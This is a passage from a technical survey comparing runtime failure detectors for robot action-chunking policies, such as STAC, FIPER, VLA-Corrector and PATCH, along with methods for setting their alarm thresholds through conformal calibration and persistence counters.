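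These averages are based on few failures. Zheng and colleagues do not give the number per task, but the policy's success rates over 20 rollouts imply roughly four to nine. One more missed failure would therefore lower a task's balanced accuracy by about 6 to 12 points. The comparison may also favour TIDE, because all the detectors used the same very strict alarm setting, which was the best of the four tried for TIDE, and FAIL-Detect ran with only one of its several possible scores. Still, TIDE also averaged 0.95 with a flow-matching policy on the same tasks, against 0.80 for FAIL-Detect, and 0.93 against 0.83 on three simulated kitchen tasks.

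### Spread among sampled chunks

A monitor can instead sample several chunks from one observation and measure how much they differ. Römer and colleagues do this in their system FIPER. For each future step i, they divide the space around the robot's hand into cells and count the share p of samples in each cell c. The action-chunk entropy is

$$s = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{c} p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}$$

They use entropy because variance can rank situations in the wrong order. Suppose half of 32 samples place the hand 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and the other half place it 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², but the samples occupy only two cells, so the entropy for that step is 1 bit. If the samples spread evenly over the 20 cm between those positions, the variance falls to about 33 cm², while the entropy rises to 4 bits if they fill 16 cells equally. The second case is more worrying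 because many of the samples move the hand straight toward the obstacle. The Gaussian formula in Adaptive Action Chunking depends only on the covariance, so it would rank the second case as less uncertain than the first.

FIPER raises an alarm only if the entropy is high and the observations look unfamiliar, adding up both scores over a window of recent policy calls. Across three simulated and two real tasks, this combination had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, against 0.74 for entropy alone and 0.67 for unfamiliar observations alone. It caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful rollouts. Raising an alarm on either signal caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and type of threshold for each method using its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

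Entropy is useless for a policy that always returns the same chunk. ACT has a random internal variable but normally sets it to its mean at run time, so every sample lands in the same cell and the entropy is always zero. Zheng and colleagues therefore could not include the entropy half of FIPER in their comparison.

Sampling can also be too slow for large policies. Seligmann and colleagues found that neither STAC nor the entropy score could run in real time with 32 samples per call, so they computed both afterwards from recorded rollouts.

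### Distance from familiar internal features

Chunks can look smooth and consistent even when the policy is in a situation it has never encountered. Some monitors therefore examine *features*, the numbers that the policy's network computes while turning an observation into an action.

FAIL-Detect can use several learned scores that need only successful rollouts for training. One of them, logpZO, trains a flow-matching model on the features of those rollouts, then runs it backwards from a new observation's features to the noise they would have come from. Unfamiliar features lead to unusually large noise values. Another score, random network distillation, which FIPER also uses for its observations, trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, random network on familiar data. The copy tends to be poor on new data. In simulation, the best balanced accuracy of FAIL-Detect's scores averaged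 about 76%, according to *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*.

VLA-FAIL uses a simpler distance. Let f_j be the features for action j just before the network's final layer, and let μ_j and Σ_j be their mean and covariance over the data on which developers fine-tuned the policy. The score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance in the chunk:

$$s = \max_{j}\,(f_j-\mu_j)^{\top}\,\Sigma_j^{-1}\,(f_j-\mu_j)$$

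This distance counts a deviation more heavily if the feature normally varies little. With a single feature, a deviation of 2 scores 4 if the standard deviation is 1, but 0.25 if the standard deviation is 4. A flow-matching policy starts from random noise, which would also make its features vary, so Seligmann and colleagues always compute them from the same noise.

However, a policy can succeed in unfamiliar conditions. Agia and colleagues tested three scores based on feature similarity on a simulated box-closing task. When they changed the size of the box, all three scores flagged every successful rollout, while the version of STAC with the best overall accuracy did not flag 93% of them. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found a problem with new tasks. It tested a Mahalanobis score with OpenVLA, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.67 on seen tasks to 0.51,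 about chance, on unseen ones.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of its two scores, chunk consistency or feature distance, is too high. Seligmann and colleagues tested it with two VLAs on six real tasks, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a score that separates failures from successes perfectly. Averaged over the twelve pairs of task and VLA, the chunk-consistency score alone reached about 0.89, the feature distance alone 0.82 and the two combined 0.86. Adding the feature distance did not improve average detection, but it often gave earlier warnings and helped when a robot kept retrying the same action.

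The same experiments show how much a score can depend on the policy. On the real tasks, STAC averaged about 0.48 with X-VLA and 0.78 with π0.5. In simulation the order reversed, with 1.00 for X-VLA and 0.45 for π0.5. An operator cannot safely assume that a score that worked on one robot will work on another.

### Probes trained on failures

A *probe* is a small network that predicts something from another network's features. *SAFE* (2025) trains a probe to output the likelihood of task failure, using successful and failed rollouts of a VLA on many tasks, and tests it on tasks it had not seen.

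SAFE treats every step of a failed rollout as a failure. If a robot reaches for a carrot, grasps it correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the reach and the grasp are also labelled failures. Park and colleagues avoid this without labelling individual steps. Their training rule requires only that the highest-scoring step of a failed rollout score above the highest-scoring step of a successful one. A second rule finds the sharpest rise in the score and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. On unseen LIBERO tasks, their probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 with OpenVLA and 0.89 with π₀, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for the better version of SAFE. STAC and the entropy score ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 on these tasks.

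*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLA-TuG, which uses the time of each failure to decide what its probe learns from. The probe learns only from the steps of a failed rollout that come before the mistake, because training on later steps could teach it to recognise a dropped object instead of a grasp that is about to slip. The probe also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, which could help an operator choose a response.

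This approach needs detailed labels. Podolinsky and colleagues released 3,180 annotated episodes with more than 288,000 sets of features. They used a Gemini model to label when and how each failure occurred in the videos, at a total cost of less than $50. The probe was therefore both trained and tested on the same model's labels of when failures occurred.

The early-detection score is the share of failures for which an alarm comes no later than the marked failure time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random at the start of rollouts would score 20. The table shows results on unseen tasks, with the better of SAFE's two versions in each row.

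| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 47.9 | 39.9 | 36.4 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T N1.7 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 17.5 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 42.3 | 28.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 47.0 | 46.2 | 28.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 21.5 |
| Real robot | 25.8 | 25.1 | not reported |

VLA-TuG did best in four of the six tests. The "up to 30%" improvement in its abstract refers to the new-skills test, where VLA-TuG beat SAFE by 8.9 points. On the real robot, both probes were only slightly better than random alarms. Early warning on new tasks is much harder than detecting a failure at some point in the rollout, which most of the other tests in this section measure.

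### What each score needs

| Score | Data needed in advance | Extra work at run time | Where it cannot be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | successful rollouts | a batch of chunks per call; 21.3 ms in Podolinsky and colleagues' test | chunks that do not overlap |
| TIDE | successful rollouts | less than 0.2 ms, including Rewind-IL's other online calculations | chunks that do not overlap |
| VLA-FAIL, both scores | the policy's fine-tuning data and successful rollouts | 1 to 3 ms | consistency score: chunks that do not overlap; feature score: no access to features or fine-tuning data |
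| FIPER's entropy score | successful rollouts | 30 to 256 chunks per call | policies that always return the same chunk |
| FAIL-Detect | successful rollouts | an additional learned model | no access to features |
| SAFE | successful and failed rollouts | 0.03 to 0.07 ms | no access to features |
| VLA-TuG | successful and failed rollouts, with failure times | 0.12 ms | no access to features |

The times come from different computers and policies, so only large differences between them mean much. Failed rollouts are also harder to collect than the table suggests, because someone has to let a real robot fail, which may damage equipment. An operator who receives a supplier's chunks but has no access to the model can use only scores such as TIDE and VLA-FAIL's consistency measure, or sampling if the supplier allows repeated calls.

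### When the policy is consistently wrong

A policy can repeat the same bad plan every time. If it freezes and keeps predicting the current position, TIDE is zero. If every sampled chunk puts a cup on the wrong shelf, the entropy is low. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss cases where a robot confidently stops or ignores its instructions, because the features and actions may look normal. A probe could learn to recognise such cases, but only if its training data includes similar enough failures.

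Agia and colleagues measured this blind spot on two simulated tasks, changing the scene in ways that mostly made the policy stall or drift off course. STAC flagged only 44% of the failures. Sentinel therefore runs a second check alongside STAC, in which a vision-language model answers questions about a video of the robot.

1. The monitor collects camera frames from the start of the task to the present.
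2. It sends them to the model with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit.
3. The model reasons about the robot's progress and answers either "ok" or "failure".
4. The robot stops if either this check or STAC raises an alarm.

The time limit helps the model distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one, but the video matters even more. When Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single image in the box-closing task, it judged every successful rollout a failure. With video, it got 91% of them right.

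Together, the two checks detected 93% of the failures on the stalling and drifting tests, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7 points. Agia and colleagues also tested ten failed and ten successful rollouts on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table. STAC detected eight of the failures with one false alarm, the video check detected nine with no false alarms, and the combination detected all ten with one false alarm.

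Speed is the main drawback. GPT-4o took an average of 14.0 s to respond in these 2024 experiments. Park and colleagues later ran a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on their own hardware, and it responded in 2.3 s. Qwen's balanced accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.84 for their probe. However, they counted a rollout as a failure if Qwen flagged even one frame, which makes false alarms more likely in long rollouts.

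A robot that queries its policy every half second would start 28 more chunks during a 14 s wait for an answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a robot that has stalled or drifted off course rarely needs an immediate response. The delay would be far too long for an arm that confidently carries a glass past the edge of the table and lets go.

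## Checking the scene while a chunk is running

A robot's cameras keep recording while a chunk runs, but the policy does not use the new images until its next call. A monitor can use them in the meantime, provided it needs much less compute than the policy. Otherwise the robot might as well query the policy more often.

The simplest monitor, which replans whenever the scene looks different from what the policy predicted, works poorly because many visible differences are harmless and some tiny ones matter. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a *world action model* (WAM), a policy that learns to predict both its actions and how the scene will change. On 50 RoboTwin tasks with randomised scenes, the robot succeeded in 87.4% of trials with a fixed Q of 64. Replanning whenever the camera image differed too much from the predicted one lowered this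 to 85.4% with compressed image features and 85.1% with pixels. A learned verifier that also used the remaining actions and the instruction reached 88.2%, taking 15 ms per check.

*Cognitive-Horizon Action Chunking* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in navigation. Adding a visual check to a simulated robot that followed five waypoints per model call increased calls by 4% and hardly changed the success rate (21.4% to 21.0%). Calls fell by 9% and the success rate rose to 23.1% when the robot instead checked for signs of arrival and for whether the controller could make the next movement.

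The four monitors below each test something narrower than whether the image has changed.

### VLA-Corrector: is the scene changing in the right direction?

Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, leave the policy as it is and add a separate network of about 40 million parameters.

1. Before deployment, the network learns from demonstrations how the policy's visual features change after an action.
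2. While a chunk runs, the monitor compares the predicted change with the change in the camera image.
3. If the mismatch persists, the monitor raises an alarm.
4. The system discards the rest of the chunk.
5. The policy computes a new chunk, and a gradient steers it towards correcting the deviation.

If Z_t stands for the features at step t and M for the added network, the mismatch after k steps is

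$$E_t = 1 - \cos\left(M(Z_t, a_t),\; Z_{t+k} - Z_t\right)$$

Predicting a change removes the static background from the comparison. Suppose there are only two features and the network predicts a change of (1, 0). If the real change is (0.9, 0.1), the mismatch, measured as one minus the cosine similarity, is 0.006. If a cup slips and the real change is (0.2, −0.9), the mismatch is 0.78. But cosine similarity ignores size, so a real change of (0.1, 0) gives a mismatch of zero even though the scene has moved only a tenth as far as predicted.

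The alarm threshold is the median of the last 15 scores plus three times their median distance from that median. Each score above it adds one to a counter, and the alarm goes off when the counter reaches five. A score below a second, lower threshold resets the counter, and a score between the two leaves it unchanged. A single odd frame therefore cannot set off the alarm on its own. After an alarm, the monitor cannot raise another for ten steps.

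For the steering, the system subtracts the real change from the predicted one. In the example this gives (1, 0) − (0.2, −0.9) = (0.8, 0.9), a direction d that would make up for the slip. While the policy turns noise into the new chunk, the system estimates the chunk's first action â and uses M to predict its effect. It then adjusts the velocity v:

$$v' = v - \eta\,\nabla_v\left[1 - \cos\left(M(Z_t, \hat a),\; d\right)\right]$$

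The strength η defaults to 1. The adjustment applies only to the first policy call after an alarm and adds 11 ms to a call that takes 232 ms. Joining the new chunk smoothly to the current motion is a separate problem.

### How much comes from truncation and how much from steering

Pan and colleagues tested the parts separately with π0.5 on MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. With Q = 50 and no monitor, the robot succeeded in 48.7% of trials. Truncation alone raised this to 60.35%, and steering raised it to 64.35%. Steering helped most on the hardest group of tasks (56.0 to 65.0%) but lowered success on the second hardest (50.0 to 47.5%).

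Truncation thus appears to account for 11.65 of the 15.65 points. But truncating a chunk also lets the policy observe the scene sooner, and a fixed Q below 50 would do that without a monitor. A later test controls for this by comparing methods that make similar numbers of policy calls, with 2,500 episodes each. The robot keeps moving during inference with every method.

| Method | Success | Policy calls per 100 steps |
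|---|---|---|
| New chunk every 26 actions | 61.3% | 3.85 |
| New chunk after an alarm, no steering | 62.4% | 4.08 |
| New chunk after an alarm, random steering | 61.9% | 4.12 |
| New chunk after an alarm, VLA-Corrector's steering | 67.1% | 3.88 |

In this test, replanning after an alarm was only 1.1 points better than replanning on a schedule, which could be chance. Most of the benefit in the first test may therefore have come from checking the scene more often rather than at the right moment. Steering added another 4.7 points in this test, while a random push of the same average strength added nothing.

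The size of the total gain is also uncertain. In two other tests in the paper, what appears to be the same set-up reached only 58.7% and 54.3%, against the same 48.7% baseline. A fixed Q of 10 reached 64.5% without a monitor, though it needed about four times as many policy calls.

On a real robot arm, VLA-Corrector raised the average success rate over nine tasks from 55.6% to 73.3%, with 20 trials per task for each method. The gain was largest when someone moved the object or its target during the task (40.0% to 68.3%) and smallest in ordinary pick-and-place (70.0% to 78.3%). The trials compared only the full system with the unmonitored policy, so we cannot tell from them which part of the system helped.

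Each check takes 27 ms and runs in parallel with the motion, so it adds almost no delay. The five-score rule takes much longer. At the real arm's rate of ten actions per second, Pan and colleagues calculate that it stops the old chunk about 400 ms after a mismatch begins. The guided call then takes another 243 ms.

On the faster robot in the earlier 50 Hz example, a 27 ms check would not fit into a 20 ms control step, so we assume one check every 40 ms. If the change is immediately obvious, the fifth high score arrives after 160 to 200 ms. Adding the check itself and 100 ms of inference gives a reaction time of about 0.29 to 0.33 s. The worst case falls from 0.6 s to 0.33 s, but the mean only from 0.35 s to about 0.26 s, because a regular policy call often comes first.

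### PATCH: is something in the arm's way?

*PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the active chunk to decide which part of the image matters. Its policies predict 100 actions at 30 Hz, so a chunk describes up to 3.3 s of motion.

1. The monitor converts the chunk into a path for the robot's hand, projects the path into the image from a camera above the table and widens it. Zhou and colleagues call the result the *projected execution corridor*.
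2. A network predicts the features of each patch in a 16 × 16 grid over the image, using recent frames, the wrist camera, the joint readings and the actions. It learns only from normal runs.
3. The monitor gives each patch a surprise score between 0 and 1, based on how unlikely its real features are under the prediction.
4. It discounts patches where the arm, the gripper or a held object explains the change.
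5. It averages the remaining surprise over the corridor and accumulates the evidence over time.
6. If the evidence stays high for a set number of frames, the robot pauses. It resumes once the affected region has stayed clear for long enough.

For a corridor with sharp edges, the score in step 5 is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{sum of the surprise scores in the corridor}}{\text{number of patches in the corridor}}$$

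Suppose the corridor covers 40 patches. A hand that fills ten of them with full surprise gives ρ = 0.25, while a box that fills 30 patches on the other side of the table gives zero because it is outside the corridor. If the next chunk sends the arm towards the box, the corridor moves and the box starts to count. Counting only changes inside the corridor matters particularly in Zhou and colleagues' set-up, where two arms work on different tasks at one table and each arm's monitor would otherwise constantly pick up the other arm's movements.

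Zhou and colleagues tested versions of the monitor on 400 short recordings from real runs. The table shows how often each version raised an alarm. The monitor should raise an alarm only for the recordings in the last column.

| Version | Clutter outside the corridor | Brief obstruction | Lasting obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the whole image | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| Patch changes anywhere | 12% | 97% | 98% |
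| Patch changes in the corridor | 4% | 91% | 97% |
| Corridor and learned prediction | 5% | 31% | 94% |
| Full PATCH | 4% | 7% | 97% |

The corridor prevents false alarms from clutter outside the arm's path, but does little to prevent them when a hand briefly enters the path. The learned prediction and the accumulated evidence handle that case. Treating such an alarm as false makes sense if the aim is to finish the task, but it also makes PATCH unsuitable as the only protection against hitting someone's hand.

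During a pause, the robot keeps its grip and the state of its policy. A simple program then chooses who should clear the obstruction. The paused robot does it if its gripper is empty and it has a suitable skill. Otherwise the program tries the other robot, and then a person. The original policy then resumes without restarting the task.

In 20 real trials with disturbances, PATCH signalled correctly in 18, resumed correctly in 18 and completed the task in 17. A monitor modelled on FIPER signalled correctly in 16 but completed the task in only six, mainly because it rarely detected that the path was clear again. A vision-language model signalled correctly in 17 and completed the task in three. It took 2.85 s per answer, compared with 18 ms per frame for PATCH, and its warnings could arrive after contact.

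### TempoWAM: will the next actions advance the task?

*Rethink Before You Execute* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TempoWAM, a system that monitors WAMs by estimating progress. TempoWAM does not need the predicted images, which some WAMs skip at run time to save computation.

1. The robot runs the first few actions of a new chunk without a check (ten in simulation, four on the real robot).
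2. A small recurrent network receives the current image, the next few actions, the instruction and its own previous estimate. It outputs the progress v, from 0 to 1, that the task should reach after those actions.
3. The system compares the rate of progress with the rate needed to finish on time.
4. If the actions would advance the task fast enough, the robot runs them and returns to step 2. Otherwise it discards the rest of the chunk and queries the policy.

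With n candidate actions, u steps already taken and an average demonstration length of N steps, the comparison is usually

$$r = \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})/n}{(1 - v_{\text{old}})/(N - u)}$$

Suppose demonstrations take 200 steps on average, and the robot has taken 100 steps and reached a progress of 0.5. To finish in 200 steps, it needs to gain 0.005 per step. If the next ten actions would bring progress to 0.54, they would gain 0.004 per step, so r, the predicted rate divided by the required rate, is 0.8. The required rate has a minimum value, which keeps the denominator from becoming too small.

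The robot continues if r is at least equal to a calibration factor. This factor starts at a value fitted to demonstrations of the task and then follows recent values of r. A second adjustment makes the rule stricter if fewer than 95% of recent episodes succeeded, so the system needs a success or failure label for each episode.

On the 50 RoboTwin tasks without randomisation, success rose from 91.7% with a fixed Q of 24 to 92.9%, while policy calls rose from 8.7 to 10.4 per successful episode. Halving the fixed Q to 12 raised calls to 16.6 without improving success. The effect varied widely between tasks. Success at opening a microwave rose from 53% to 83%, while ringing a bell stayed at 100% with a third fewer calls. On LIBERO, average success stayed at 97.25% and calls fell by 16%.

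Ye and colleagues also ran three real-world tasks with 30 trials each. On the easiest task, the success rate stayed at 90% with 27% fewer policy calls. On the hardest, it rose from 50.0% to 63.3%, which is four more successes, with 16% more calls. Each check uses at most 3.5% of the resources of a policy call.

Each of the network's training labels is the fraction of the demonstration's time that has passed. These labels don't work when a task revisits the same scene. Ye and colleagues joined each demonstration of one task to a reversed copy of itself, so that every image appeared once early and once late, and the network learned nothing useful. Wiping a table back and forth could cause the same problem.

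### SV-VLA: would a fresh look suggest the same action?

*Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SV-VLA, a system that pairs a large planner with a small verifier. The planner produces a chunk of 64 actions, along with internal features that summarise the situation. The verifier combines those features with the current image to predict what the next action should be. If its prediction differs from the planned action by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system discards the rest of the chunk and calls the planner again.

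The robot never executes the verifier's own action. When the developers used the verifier to control the arm, success on LIBERO-Spatial fell to 15.5%, compared with 83.0% for the full system. A network that is far too weak to do the task can therefore still be useful as a monitor, but it needs the current image. Without that image, success was 63.7%, below the 68.0% of the planner with no verifier.

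On three LIBERO suites, SV-VLA raised average success from 79.5% to 90.9%. A fixed Q of 8 reached 96.0% but needed 14.5 planner calls per episode, compared with 6.7 for SV-VLA. Each planner call took 1,373 ms and each check 81 ms. The method is meant to check at every step, but the paper reports only 13.3 checks per episode. If SV-VLA's episodes were about as long as the Q = 8 runs, which lasted about 116 steps, it checked roughly once every nine steps. It is therefore unclear how quickly the verifier would react on a real robot.

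### The four monitors compared

| Monitor | Trigger | Time from a visible change to the alarm | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Corrector | features change in the wrong direction | five high scores, about 400 ms at 10 Hz | 27 ms; policy call 232 ms |
| PATCH | lasting surprise in the arm's path | a set number of frames at 30 Hz | 18 ms |
| TempoWAM | next actions would bring too little progress | up to ten actions in simulation, four on the real robot, if the first check catches it | 0.3 to 3.5% of a policy call |
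| SV-VLA | planned action differs from the verifier's | one check | 81 ms; planner call 1,373 ms |

The next table gives success rates, with policy calls per episode in brackets. PATCH is missing because it pauses the robot instead of calling the policy again, and Zhou and colleagues did not run the disturbed trials without a monitor.

| Monitor and test | Long fixed Q | With the monitor | Shorter fixed Q |
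|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Corrector, RoboTwin | Q = 50: 65.4% (5.7) | 73.1% (6.9) | Q = 30: 69.4% (9.4) |
| TempoWAM, RoboTwin | Q = 24: 91.7% (8.7) | 92.9% (10.4) | Q = 12: 91.6% (16.6) |
| SV-VLA, LIBERO | Q = 64: 79.5% (4.2) | 90.9% (6.7) | Q = 8: 96.0% (14.5) |

The monitors were tested with different policies, so the table can't be used to rank them. The last column gives the more demanding comparison, against a shorter fixed Q. VLA-Corrector and TempoWAM did better than the shorter Q with fewer policy calls. SV-VLA made fewer than half as many calls, but its success rate was five points lower.

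### Slow drift and changes outside the view

VLA-Corrector's threshold depends on the median of recent scores, so if the mismatch grows slowly, the threshold rises with it and the alarm may never go off. After eight steps, a sudden mismatch also makes up more than half of the 15-score window and sets the median. If the first correction fails, the alarm could therefore stay off after the ten-step waiting period ends. Pan and colleagues describe resetting the counter after an alarm, but they don't describe resetting the window.

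TempoWAM has a related weakness. Suppose r drops from 1 to 0.5 and stays there. In Ye and colleagues' settings, strictness starts at 0.8 and the calibration factor moves halfway towards r after each decision, so the robot replans twice and then accepts the slower pace. It would still replan if progress stopped completely. SV-VLA's threshold is fixed at 0.2, but SV-VLA checks each action separately, so many small deviations can add up without any of them reaching the threshold.

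PATCH guards against one form of this problem. Where a patch is surprising, the monitor stores its own prediction in memory instead of the real features, so an obstacle does not come to count as normal just because it stays there. A change slow enough to cause little surprise in any frame could still enter the memory.

Another solution is to compare every new image with the one the policy used for the current chunk, so that slow changes add up until the next policy call. *React When You Need To* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to score the change 15 times a second and calls the policy early after two high scores in a row. The network learns which changes matter from demonstrations in which people had to adjust to a moving obstacle or target. Training took 200 demonstrations per task, 160 of them with such changes. The method averaged 95% success across three real-robot settings,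 55 percentage points above the best alternative. The checks and the policy run alternately on one graphics card, so nothing monitors the scene during a policy call.

Each monitor also has faults that its score does not measure. PATCH discounts changes around the gripper and any held object, so it may miss an object slipping from the robot's grasp. If somebody moves a target outside the corridor, PATCH also ignores the change until a later chunk heads there. TempoWAM may continue towards a person's hand if the planned actions still appear to advance the task. SV-VLA can raise a false alarm when the planner goes left around an obstacle and the verifier would go right. It also misses errors that both networks make.

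If the cameras do not show a change, none of these systems registers a mismatch until the change's effects become visible. Pan and colleagues report failures when the gripper blocked the view and in tight insertions where friction or a small height error mattered and the arm had no force sensor. PATCH needs fixed, calibrated cameras and scores only the view from above, although it uses joint effort to avoid false alarms during contact. *LIBERO-MAX* measures the effect of such delays as *stale-action exposure*, the number of queued actions that the robot still carries out after a change. For VLA-Corrector's real arm, the exposure would be four or five actions if the change is visible immediately, and possibly the rest of the chunk if it happens behind the gripper.

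## Setting alarm thresholds when checks are repeated

A monitor stops the robot when its score rises above a set threshold. If the threshold is too low, the robot keeps stopping when nothing is wrong, and if it is too high, the robot continues through real failures. Choosing a threshold is harder when the monitor runs while the robot is executing a chunk of actions, because it may check the score hundreds of times in one task and a single false alarm can stop the robot.

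### The split conformal threshold

The developers of TIDE, FIPER, SAFE and several other monitors set thresholds by *split conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs only scores from successful runs. They set aside n such scores for calibration, choose a false-alarm rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th smallest:

$$\hat q = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

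The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 19 scores and α = 0.05, k is 19, so the threshold is the largest calibration score. If k is larger than n, no finite threshold can achieve the requested rate.

The method assumes that the new score and the calibration scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it exceeds all 19 calibration scores with probability 1/20. Independent runs of the same policy on the same task are exchangeable, but runs on a new task, under different lighting or after a policy update are generally not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

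The guarantee covers only the chance that one new score from a successful run exceeds the threshold. It does not cover missed failures, so even a monitor that outputs random numbers can satisfy it. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. In the example, the true false-alarm rate is above 10% whenever all 19 calibration scores fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%.

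### More checks, more false alarms

If each check has a false-alarm probability p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in m checks is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

A 12-second task at 50 Hz has 600 control steps. A monitor can check at every step or once per chunk, which means 24 checks if the robot runs 25 actions at a time.

| False-alarm rate per check | At least one in 600 checks | At least one in 24 checks |
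|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 100% | 71% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 2.4% |

To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole task at 1%, the monitor could raise at most one false alarm in about 60,000 checks if it checks every step, or one in about 2,400 if it checks once per chunk.

In practice, high scores tend to come in groups because camera frames taken 20 ms apart are nearly identical. If high scores always came in bursts of ten frames, a rate of 0.1% per frame would mean 0.06 bursts per task, and only about 6% of tasks would have a false alarm, compared with 45% if scores were independent. Checking once per chunk would still give about 2.4%, so the advantage of checking less often would be much smaller. Checking less often could also leave a real failure unnoticed for half a second.

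### Why TIDE needed a strict threshold

Harmless high scores can also recur at the same points in every run. Zheng and colleagues found that TIDE, the score for disagreement between overlapping chunks, jumps briefly when one subtask ends and another begins. They set its threshold on single frames, using pooled scores from ten successful episodes at 30 Hz, and tried four false-alarm rates per frame. Lowering the rate from 0.05 to 0.001 steadily raised average balanced accuracy from 0.51 to 0.95, because the looser thresholds had flagged the harmless jumps.

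The strictest threshold caught 92% of failures, and a looser one must flag at least as many. A balanced accuracy of 0.51 at the 0.05 setting therefore means that at least 90% of successful rollouts also set off an alarm.

The strict threshold raised alarms on only 2% of successful rollouts, although the independence formula would predict 45% for a 20-second episode at 30 Hz. This is probably because the highest scores were concentrated in a few moments. If the ten calibration episodes had 600 frames each, only five of the 6,000 frames would lie above the threshold, and a single jump could account for all five. The rate per frame therefore does not predict how often a successful task will be interrupted, and is best treated as a setting to tune. The conformal guarantee also does not strictly apply, because neighbouring frames are not exchangeable.

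### Setting the threshold on whole episodes

A safer approach is to take the highest score from each of the n successful calibration episodes and apply the conformal formula to those maxima. A new successful run then has at most a probability α of raising even one alarm during the whole episode, even if scores are correlated between frames. The threshold also accounts for the number of checks, provided the monitor runs as often during calibration as it does in use. More frequent checks tend to produce higher maxima, and therefore a higher threshold.

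This approach needs many episodes. The lowest rate that n episodes can guarantee is 1/(n+1).

| Successful calibration episodes | Lowest rate they can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

A policy that succeeds two times in three would need about 150 rollouts to produce 99 successes. Published tests often use far fewer successes. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful rollouts per task and a 5% rate, so its threshold was the largest of the 19 maxima. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 calibration successes per run on their real robot, too few for any rate below about 7%.

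Römer and colleagues call using episode maxima simple but conservative. A constant threshold has to be above the harmless jumps at subtask changes, so it may be too high for the quiet periods between them. A threshold that varies over time could do better, but only if rollouts reach each phase at about the same time. Podolinsky and colleagues compared both types in simulated tests, using the same probe and a 20% target. The constant threshold caught 72.9% of failures by the time they occurred and the varying one 54.4%, with similar false-alarm rates (19.2% and 18.0%).

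In those tests, the constant threshold met the 20% target in only 57% of runs, even on tasks that the developers had used for calibration. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the average rate was just below the target and individual runs varied around it. On new tasks, the average rose to 37.2% because the scores were no longer exchangeable. The alternative in VLA-TuG bounds false alarms and missed failures together. On familiar tasks, it met its targets in every run where it returned a threshold, but for targets of 15% or more it returned none in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs.

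*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that raising an alarm when any one of several detectors fires can increase false alarms. With two detectors, limiting each to a 2.5% false-alarm rate keeps the combined rate at or below 5%, but calibration then needs at least 39 successful episodes instead of 19.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the policy fails, so an operator cannot work it out from the false-alarm rate alone, even if that rate is accurate. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of successes. If the policy fails in a third of its tasks, 90% of the alarms are real. If it fails in 2% of its tasks, only 27% of the alarms are real. As a policy improves, its operator therefore needs a stricter threshold to keep the alarms credible.

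### Long rollouts can make a monitor look good

Failed rollouts often last until a time limit, while successful ones end early, so a monitor has more chances to flag the failures. Suppose a monitor raises alarms at random, with a 1% chance per check, and successes last 24 checks while failures last 72. It will flag 52% of failures and 21% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.65, even though its alarms don't depend on what the robot does.

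*EgoOddball* (2026) cites an extreme example from another monitoring paper, RESCUE, in which a score that only counted chunk boundaries separated failures from successes perfectly. In the same paper, controlling for early exposure lowered a progress monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. SAFE guards against this effect by cutting all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one.

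### Waiting for several high scores

A *persistence counter* raises an alarm only after L high scores in a row. If checks are independent and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, requiring two high scores in a row would lower the chance of a false alarm in 600 checks from 99.8% to about 6%. The benefit is much smaller when scores are correlated, because a single harmless jump can keep several scores high in a row. For example, a jump that lasts ten frames will trigger a five-frame counter.

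The counter delays every alarm by L − 1 check intervals after the first high score.

| Time between checks | Added delay, two in a row | Added delay, five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms (every step at 50 Hz) | 20 ms | 80 ms |
| 33 ms (30 Hz) | 33 ms | 133 ms |
| 100 ms (10 Hz) | 100 ms | 400 ms |
| 500 ms (once per 25-action chunk at 50 Hz) | 0.5 s | 2 s |

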